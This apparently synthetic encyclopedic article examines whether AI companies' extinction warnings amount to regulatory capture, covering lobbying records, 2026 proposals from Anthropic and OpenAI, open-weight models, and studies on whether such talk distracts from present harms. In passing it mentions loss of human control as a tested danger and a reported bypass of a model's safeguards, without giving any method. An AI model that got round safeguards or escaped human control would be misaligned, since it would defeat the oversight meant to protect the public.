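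Under this definition, lobbying for a good rule is not capture, and neither is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one. If legislators write a clumsy law on their own and it happens to ruin small firms, that isn't capture either, because the large firms benefit only by chance. But an industry that talks a government out of a rule the public needs has captured that government, even if no competitor suffers.

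People disagree about what the public interest in AI is. When Wei and colleagues asked about it in 17 interviews with policy experts, they collected 14 goals. A strict licensing law that makes Anthropic richer will still look like protection to someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, but like a gift to Anthropic to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. So nobody can decide whether such a law is regulatory capture without first taking a view on whether the warnings are true.

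### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere people and self-interested ones can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for it in public or even meet the Baptists.

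Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* sees something very similar in AI now to what happened with meat inspection in 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the American public that year, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. They fought mainly over who would pay for the inspectors, and they won. The Treasury paid, and their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. But a law that helps large meatpackers can also protect the public from rotten meat.

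The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023. The idea fits the dispute better than a corporate plot does, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Hinton can be a Baptist while an AI company is a bootlegger. Amodei can be both, because he has feared AI since at least 2013 and now owns part of a company that sells it.

In Yandle's story, Baptists and bootleggers both want the bars shut on Sunday, but only the Baptists would also want the police to raid illegal stills. Similarly, the exemptions, fees and penalties that supporters of an AI law want may reveal self-interest.

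### Why a fixed cost favours size

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. (The figures in this example are invented.) A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion would hardly notice, because it would be spending only 0.05% of that. A company with yearly revenue of $40 million would have to spend half of it, and would probably close or stop training its own models.

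The large company still pays its $20 million, so it comes out ahead only if it wins enough business from the companies that close. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million in sales to break even, which equals the total sales of two and a half of the small companies. Lobbying for such a law would make sense only if the law drove out many small competitors, or one that would have grown large.

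Now suppose the legislators exempt every company with a revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% of revenue | 3.3% of revenue |
| $40 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |

Under the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the largest still pays, so the smallest now has the advantage. The company with $600 million is now worst off, and it may be the largest company's most serious challenger.

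Delay can cost more than compliance. If the $40 billion company expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10%, each month of waiting for approval costs it about $330 million in sales, more than 16 times its yearly bill for tests and lawyers. A startup with a weaker, exempt model doesn't have to wait. So a rule that requires the most capable models to be tested before release hurts the leading companies most, unless the regulator deals faster with companies it already knows.

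### The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Critics of the companies still cite this, because licensing is a common way for an industry to keep newcomers out. Six days later, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant threshold without licences or audits. That would have spared nearly all startups, although it could still have stopped a newcomer from catching up with OpenAI. Altman later dropped the idea, telling another Senate hearing in May 2025 that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

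Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that Sacks was already saying in May 2025 that Anthropic made sensational headlines out of legitimate concerns, and that there was "an agenda" behind this. In October, after the company's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups because it works with tens of thousands of them, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. His reply addresses startups that build products on Claude, which are Anthropic's customers, but not startups that train their own models, which are its competitors.

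In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn adds that many industries thrive under safety regulation, and that licensing doesn't always lead to regulatory capture.

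After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead" without the government. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, in which he says the two companies already have a duopoly and should stop asking for an antitrust exception "so you can form a cartel". On the left, Noah wants AI regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

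The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups gain when rules are light. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some talk about capture, including statements by LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz. These interests are a reason to check the accusation, as with the warnings themselves, and one way to check it is to look at the companies' record on particular laws.

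### What the companies asked for

#### Before 2026

Altman called for regulation in public, but his company had been asking for less of it in Brussels. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the year before that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The draft AI Act would have imposed strict duties on high-risk systems. The later text of the Act included several changes that OpenAI had suggested.

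California's Senate Bill 1047 tested the companies more directly in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes to weaken it, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

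Even a company that wanted to capture the government would have opposed this bill, because it exempted small developers and so would have burdened large companies without protecting anyone from competition. The episode therefore doesn't prove that the companies don't want regulation as a barrier to competitors, although their defenders sometimes cite it as proof.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies can use the language of safety to argue against laws. A company can say that its tests for dangerous abilities are rigorous, so the public can rely on its voluntary promises, and also that the science of testing is young, so legislators should wait. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the youth of this science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI told the US government much the same in 2023. Yew and Judge compare the tactic to backburning,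 in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire can't cross it.

Their argument is conceptual. They offer no quantitative evidence, and they can't show that legislators would have passed stricter laws if the companies had kept quiet. Amodei also has a respectable reason for his caution. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that if Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little may well end up taking 95% of the effort. Congress would need much longer to fix a bad law than a company would to fix its own list.

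The laws that passed were less demanding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported both. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators added mandatory outside audits to RAISE but removed them after fierce opposition. They also added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed them. Illinois kept mandatory audits in SB 315, which Anthropic also supported.

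CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This looks more like the kind of capture in which an industry gets rules it can accept than the kind Stigler described, in which rules shield the leading companies from competitors. It could also be ordinary compromise. Anthropic supported the Illinois audits, which suggests that not every company was pushing for the weakest possible law.

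#### The proposals of June 2026

Amodei argues in his June essay that publishing safety plans is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they can fly. Under his proposal, outside experts would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release or reverse it.

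Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), with the essay. The framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

This is the version with the exemption in the invented example. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with US states, told WIRED about the revenue threshold: "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Anthropic's proposal could also cover a startup with no revenue because of its research budget. These few companies are the most likely to challenge Anthropic.

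Townhall's columnist complained that Amodei's September essay never mentions product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes. He argues that a large company can easily afford audits, whereas its liability grows with the harm its product causes. Anthropic's June proposal partly answers him, because passing its tests would not give a company immunity from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic also says that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic recommends. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) notes that President Trump wants Congress to override them.

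It is harder to rule out that the proposal would help Anthropic against its rivals. Anthropic already publishes much of what the proposal would require, so it would have less to change than a company that doesn't. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law and force "competitors … to be operating at that level". The competitors harmed would be other large companies with looser practices, not startups. Amodei also asks for tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back the Chinese developers whose free models compete with Claude. Both measures would help Anthropic, but someone with Amodei's fears would also recommend them.

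OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal explains how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure the dangers, set the thresholds or choose the assessors. Overriding state law would relieve OpenAI of duties.

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules in an essay and endorsed four California bills. According to Malone News, the essay's last section was headed "Use the window". The heading is unusually direct evidence that a company saw public alarm as an opportunity. But campaigners also act quickly when the public is paying attention, and endorsing four state bills suggests that OpenAI was not trying to escape regulation.

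### Open-weight models

The charge is strongest when it concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and change. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after publication, and users can remove the safeguards.

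Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. An open model could fail this test while an equally capable closed model passed. A revenue threshold would not exempt Meta, which spends far more than $1 billion a year on research. Townhall calls Meta the competitor most exposed to such a law. It says Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones and argues that regulation could keep them there.

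Whether this is capture depends on what the test measures. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it is more dangerous than selling access to it, and a rule that treats the two differently serves its purpose. If the test measures something harmless, the rule mainly protects companies that sell closed models. Amodei told Kahn's readers, in effect, that open models only partly address concentrated power, because people still need a lot of computing power to run them.

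Sacks also defended open models in July 2026, when he objected to claims that Chinese developers had built theirs on stolen intellectual property. American startups such as Cursor have built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and he said that treating such models as tainted would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Because that dispute is about theft, it is not evidence that warnings about catastrophe win favourable rules, even if he is right about Anthropic's motives.

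### Money, meetings and evidence

Much of the AI industry's political money has gone to groups that oppose strict rules, which suggests that the industry as a whole does not expect safety rules to protect it. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise unlimited sums), had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave personally. Meta set up super PACs of its own. However, in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

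This split makes an industry-wide scheme unlikely. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, since Anthropic may hope that regulation will hurt its rivals more than itself, or may believe what it says. Brockman's case is stranger, because his company asks for mandatory rules while he pays for a campaign against many of the politicians who want to write them.

Companies also influence policy in ways that leave fewer traces. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, showing them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asking which ones mattered. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

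| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use regulation against competitors, and two of those dismissed it. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money to need protection, which no longer applies now that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The other said that regulatory barriers don't matter when a new competitor already has to pay for "billion-dollar training runs", which is still a good point. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy. The group was small and gave these opinions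 nearly three years ago, but they show that the danger Sacks describes is very different from the one that worried specialists.

The arguments that companies use also suggest that fear of superintelligence isn't their main political tool. Under agenda-setting, Wei and colleagues mostly describe companies telling officials that regulation would stifle innovation or mean losing the race with China. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 100 news articles by hand and found 249 instances of what they class as capture. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest. Their definition is wide enough to include breaking copyright and privacy law, and they don't claim to measure how much capture there is. Still, if fear of superintelligence were the industry's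 main tool, it should have been among the most common arguments.

Written comments to government agencies are easier to study because anyone can read them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They wanted to know whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

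Tran and colleagues found that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. They conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through superior information.

But citations don't measure influence. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, and a company that can talk to the agency privately may not bother to include citations in its public comments. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited laws about three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave some of the citing to them. The study also didn't examine whether comments that mentioned catastrophe had more effect than others.

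### Who would do the testing

Both Amodei's essay and Anthropic's proposal rely on outside evaluators, whom AI companies could capture even if the law itself were fair. Sacks says that METR, the group most likely to get the work, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warns that private regulators who sell their services to AI companies may help them cheat. Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to banks paying agencies to rate their bonds.

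Anthropic's proposal includes ways to keep evaluators independent of the developers they audit. Evaluators could be required to have no financial interest in the developer, a common fund could pay them, and the government could assign them at random in risky cases. The proposal recommends some of these measures and only suggests others. A law that kept the audits but dropped the random assignment and the common fund would suit the companies well, and few voters would notice the difference.

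Groups other than technology companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Its greater concern is that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a powerful agency to protect their jobs from AI.

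### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

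perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word. Models actually work with fragments of words, but the idea is the same. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and improving to one in four lowers its perplexity to 4.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can become much more skilled this way without getting better at predicting text.

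Such a limit would not keep startups out, because it would restrict only the companies with the best models and give everyone else time to catch up. It could still suit the leaders, since each could spend less on training if it knew that the other had stopped too. Their customers, however, would wait longer for better models. This is why antitrust law normally forbids competitors to make such agreements, and why Sacks speaks of a cartel. He proposes instead that each company slow down alone, but that would not remove each company's fear that the other will keep going.

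The choice of measure also matters commercially, because a perplexity limit would least restrict whichever company relies most on reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know enough about how the two companies train their models to say whether OpenAI's proposal or Anthropic's objection is more self-serving.

### Which rules would help the largest companies

| Rule | Largest closed developers | Smaller and open-weight developers |
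|---|---|---|
| Licences or audits for every developer | Gain, if competitors close | Small ones may not survive |
| Testing only above a size threshold | Pay for tests and wait for approval | Small ones are exempt, but large open-weight ones may fail |
| A weak federal law that overrides state laws | Gain from fewer duties | Also gain, but had fewer duties to begin with |
| Full liability for harm | Have the most to lose | Risk grows with the number of users |
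| Government power to block releases | Lose sales during each delay | Lose little if their models are behind the frontier |
| Agreed limits on capability | Save on training but can't extend their lead | Have time to catch up |

The rule that would most clearly favour OpenAI and Anthropic is a licence requirement for all AI developers, but neither company's 2026 proposals ask for one. A weak federal law would also help them, and OpenAI's proposal is closer to this than Anthropic's. Giving the government power to block releases would probably hurt them most, although a company with good contacts in Washington might fear it less than a rival without them.

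In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, although no law gave the government the power to stop the company from doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic urged Congress to require independent safety tests, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut both models off for everyone, after what the company says was about 90 minutes' warning. Officials justified the ban by citing a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic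 disputed how serious the bypass was and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Both models were still offline two weeks later, when FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported on the talks.

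## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Most of the rules AI companies proposed in 2026 deal with catastrophes. Many critics object less to the content of these rules than to the time legislators and journalists spend on catastrophe, because AI already harms people in more ordinary ways. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers.

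Crowding out happens when attention to one problem reduces the attention given to another. Calling this a "distraction" also implies that the neglected problem deserved the attention more. If AI has a real chance of killing everyone, legislators should spend some time on that, even if it delays their work on copyright. Researchers can measure whether crowding out occurs, but people who disagree about the size of the danger will still disagree about whether the shift in attention is a mistake.

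### The distraction argument

The argument has four premises:

- People and institutions have limited attention.
- Talk of extinction takes up some of it.
- That attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, such as bias, surveillance, bad working conditions or the use of copyrighted work.
- AI companies gain from the shift.

Few people dispute that attention is limited, but it is harder to show where the attention given to extinction would otherwise have gone. An article about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software, but it might also replace a favorable review of a chatbot or a story about football.

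The best-known critics made this argument in spring 2023, after the pause letter cited a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

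DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, published the critics' reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They attribute the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and ask regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. So the critics also care about who gets the blame, because a story about a machine that escapes control can leave out the company that built it.

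Whittaker made a similar point in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, an interview from the week Hinton explained why he had left Google. She said his warnings distracted people from "what's real on the ground", above all that a handful of corporations control the technology. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found this stunning, because the people AI harms now often already have the least security.

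AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve every problem would seem to justify whatever it takes to build it. It cites Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that people won't coordinate to fix the climate anyway, whereas AI might fix it. The institute also thinks talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and they have even less standing in a debate about superintelligence.

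Belsunces Gonçalves calls the extinction warnings "wishful worries". Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, credits that phrase and its opposite, "actual agonies", to Brock (2019). Wishful worries don't have to be about extinction. Sharma writes about AI that can't do what its sellers claim, such as software that is supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. Legislators who ask only whether such software is biased assume that it works.

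Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the newest version of the argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They compare fear of AI with a moral panic, in which the public's outrage far exceeds the harm. Moral panics usually target a marginal group, and outsiders such as politicians and newspapers stir them up. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the companies that make AI are stirring up this one, and that the confusion helps those companies by diverting attention from real harms. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure attention.

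These critics are not fully independent of one another. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, and Hanna directs research at DAIR. Their organisations also need funders to care about present harms.

Some people who want more attention for present harms also take longer-term ones seriously. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepts both concerns but argues that extreme positions about superintelligence lead to poor analysis.

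#### Whether companies gain from the shift

*AGI Hype*, a short essay on the industry's incentives, considers four cases. If AGI arrives, nobody can predict what will happen to AI companies, whatever laws are in force. If it doesn't arrive, laws about ordinary AI products will restrict the companies, while laws about AGI will leave them free to sell those products under few rules. So a company that cares only about profit should want legislators to focus on AGI.

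This reasoning assumes that legislators will write laws about either AGI or present harms, but not both, and that laws about AGI cost the companies little. But an independent test that delays a new model can cost a frontier developer far more than a transparency rule. A frightened legislator may also want more regulation of every kind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think this would make it risky for a company to use talk of extinction as a distraction. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

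Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, says in its *AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky* that the companies' real fear is "Regulation today." OpenAI's record gives her some support, since it lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation in public. The lobbying shows that the company wanted lighter rules, but not that talk of extinction helped it get them.

### Three places to look

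Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms among citizens, in the news, or in the schedules and budgets of legislators and funders. Evidence about one of these does not settle what happens in the others. Voters might worry about biased software just as much as before while their parliament spends the year on superintelligence. A ministry might write rules for hiring software even when newspapers focus on extinction.

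### What citizens worry about

The best evidence about citizens comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

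Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

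Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. Not every study included all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
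| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of those would probably look significant by chance.

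The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of existential harm, so they had clearly taken the headlines in. If the distraction argument were right about citizens, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but they fell in only one of the table's seven rows on immediate harm.

In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance. The larger third study found no such fall. Its change of +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, implies a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4. A fall of half a point on the ten-point scale is therefore very unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The studies also differed in design. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one statement of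 each kind, whereas those in the third rated all of them.

Participants in every group in the third study thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

Reading five headlines once is very different from following three years of news. Repeated warnings could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them. The participants were also ordinary citizens who had signed up for online studies, not officials. They could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself concluded only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of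 Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Arvind Narayanan, who doubts the extinction scenarios, responded to the study by admitting he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before the study came out. He added that campaigners on the two sides had often benefited from each other's policy work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

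### Space in the news

Extinction takes up less of the news than its critics might expect. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from around the world by the risks they covered:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

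The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can cover several risks. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on societal risk, societal risk would have lost only about seven articles in a hundred. Environmental harm is more vulnerable because fewer than two articles in a hundred covered it. Losing one of those to an article on extinction would cut coverage of environmental harm by a third or more.

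*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a different list of risks, with environmental and socioeconomic harms in a single category, so the two studies' figures for the environment are not comparable. The combined category received the most emphasis, though the pattern varied considerably between countries. Neither study suggests that extinction dominated the news, but both came out before the 2026 resignations and calls for a slowdown, when extinction's share of coverage may well have been higher.

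The share of AI coverage given to present harms can also fall while the number of articles about them rises. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in one year, of which 300 concern present harms. The next year it publishes 3,000, of which 300 concern extinction and 750 concern present harms. The share for present harms has dropped from 30% to 25%, but readers get two and a half times as many articles about them. A proper test would be to count the articles on present harms each week and check whether the number falls just after a burst of extinction coverage.

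Extinction talk may change what the debate is about even if it takes up little of that debate. The AI Now Institute complains that such talk has reduced the policy debate to whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) offer some support for this in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identified three main debates, including one about the morality of using AI, in which the choice between slowing down and speeding up was central. They did not test whether warnings had caused this.

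### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works on AI policy and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked for signs that present harms had lost attention or money after the warnings of that spring.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings. But interest in AI was rising generally, so Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to control for this. For most topics and critics, he could not distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk from zero. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in that interest, a fairly small effect. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell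 slightly in the model. Copyright covers far more than AI, and Grunewald acknowledges that causes he left out could have distorted all these results.

The grant figures are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

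So groups working on present harms kept receiving money, and the warnings may even have helped by making AI a more prominent cause. But the figures cover only a few recipients in a single year, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. The figures also don't show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT had increased interest in every kind of AI problem, and the groups might have gained even more without the warnings.

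### The time of legislators and officials

The clearest case of competition for attention is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The summit's time was fixed, so hours spent on one subject were unavailable for another.

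The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or disinformation, but that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also focus on global warming rather than local air pollution. The extinction warnings took up most of the agenda, but there might have been no summit without them, since the government would probably not have invited world leaders to Bletchley Park to discuss biased hiring software.

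*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also thought nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days before the summit, addressed both concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and "legislative attention" away from existing ones. She called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which set back both causes.

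The order did have gaps. Sharma points out that it never mentioned software that supposedly detects emotions, though it was one of the longest executive orders ever. But extinction talk is a poor explanation for this gap, because Congress had neglected the problem for years before the extinction warnings of 2023. Whittaker told a House committee in January 2020 that such software had no scientific consensus behind it, and Sharma found only one substantive discussion of it in Congress after that hearing.

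California's legislature worked on both kinds of harm in 2024. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. Swoboda and colleagues count this as evidence against distraction. Newsom's decisions show that politicians can favour present harms when they consider both kinds, but the legislature had still spent months on a bill that didn't become law. Researchers have counted what legislators say in speeches in 33 parliaments, but such counts can't show how legislators would otherwise have used that time.

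### Whether the worries reinforce each other

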